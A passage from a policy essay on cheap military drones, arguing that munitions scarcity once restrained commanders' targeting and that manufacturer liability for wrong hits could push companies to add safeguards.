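Limited stocks can restrain commanders too. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that operations in 2026 exposed the "insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks". A commander with ten missiles has to choose the ten targets that matter most, whether or not she cares about restraint. Cheap production removes that pressure. With 1,000 drones, she can attack targets she would never have used a missile on, including soldiers in twos and threes. She won't necessarily attack everything she can, because rules of engagement still apply, but those rules then have to prevent attacks that scarcity used to prevent.

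Liability could give companies a reason to add safeguards without being told to, by making them pay for wrong hits. If a company had to pay even $10,000 for each of the 70 wrong hits in the earlier example, it would owe $700,000, more than the $200,000 cost of the sensors that prevent them. In the United States, however, liability is a weak restraint because manufacturers are indemnified, a protection Cummings would end.
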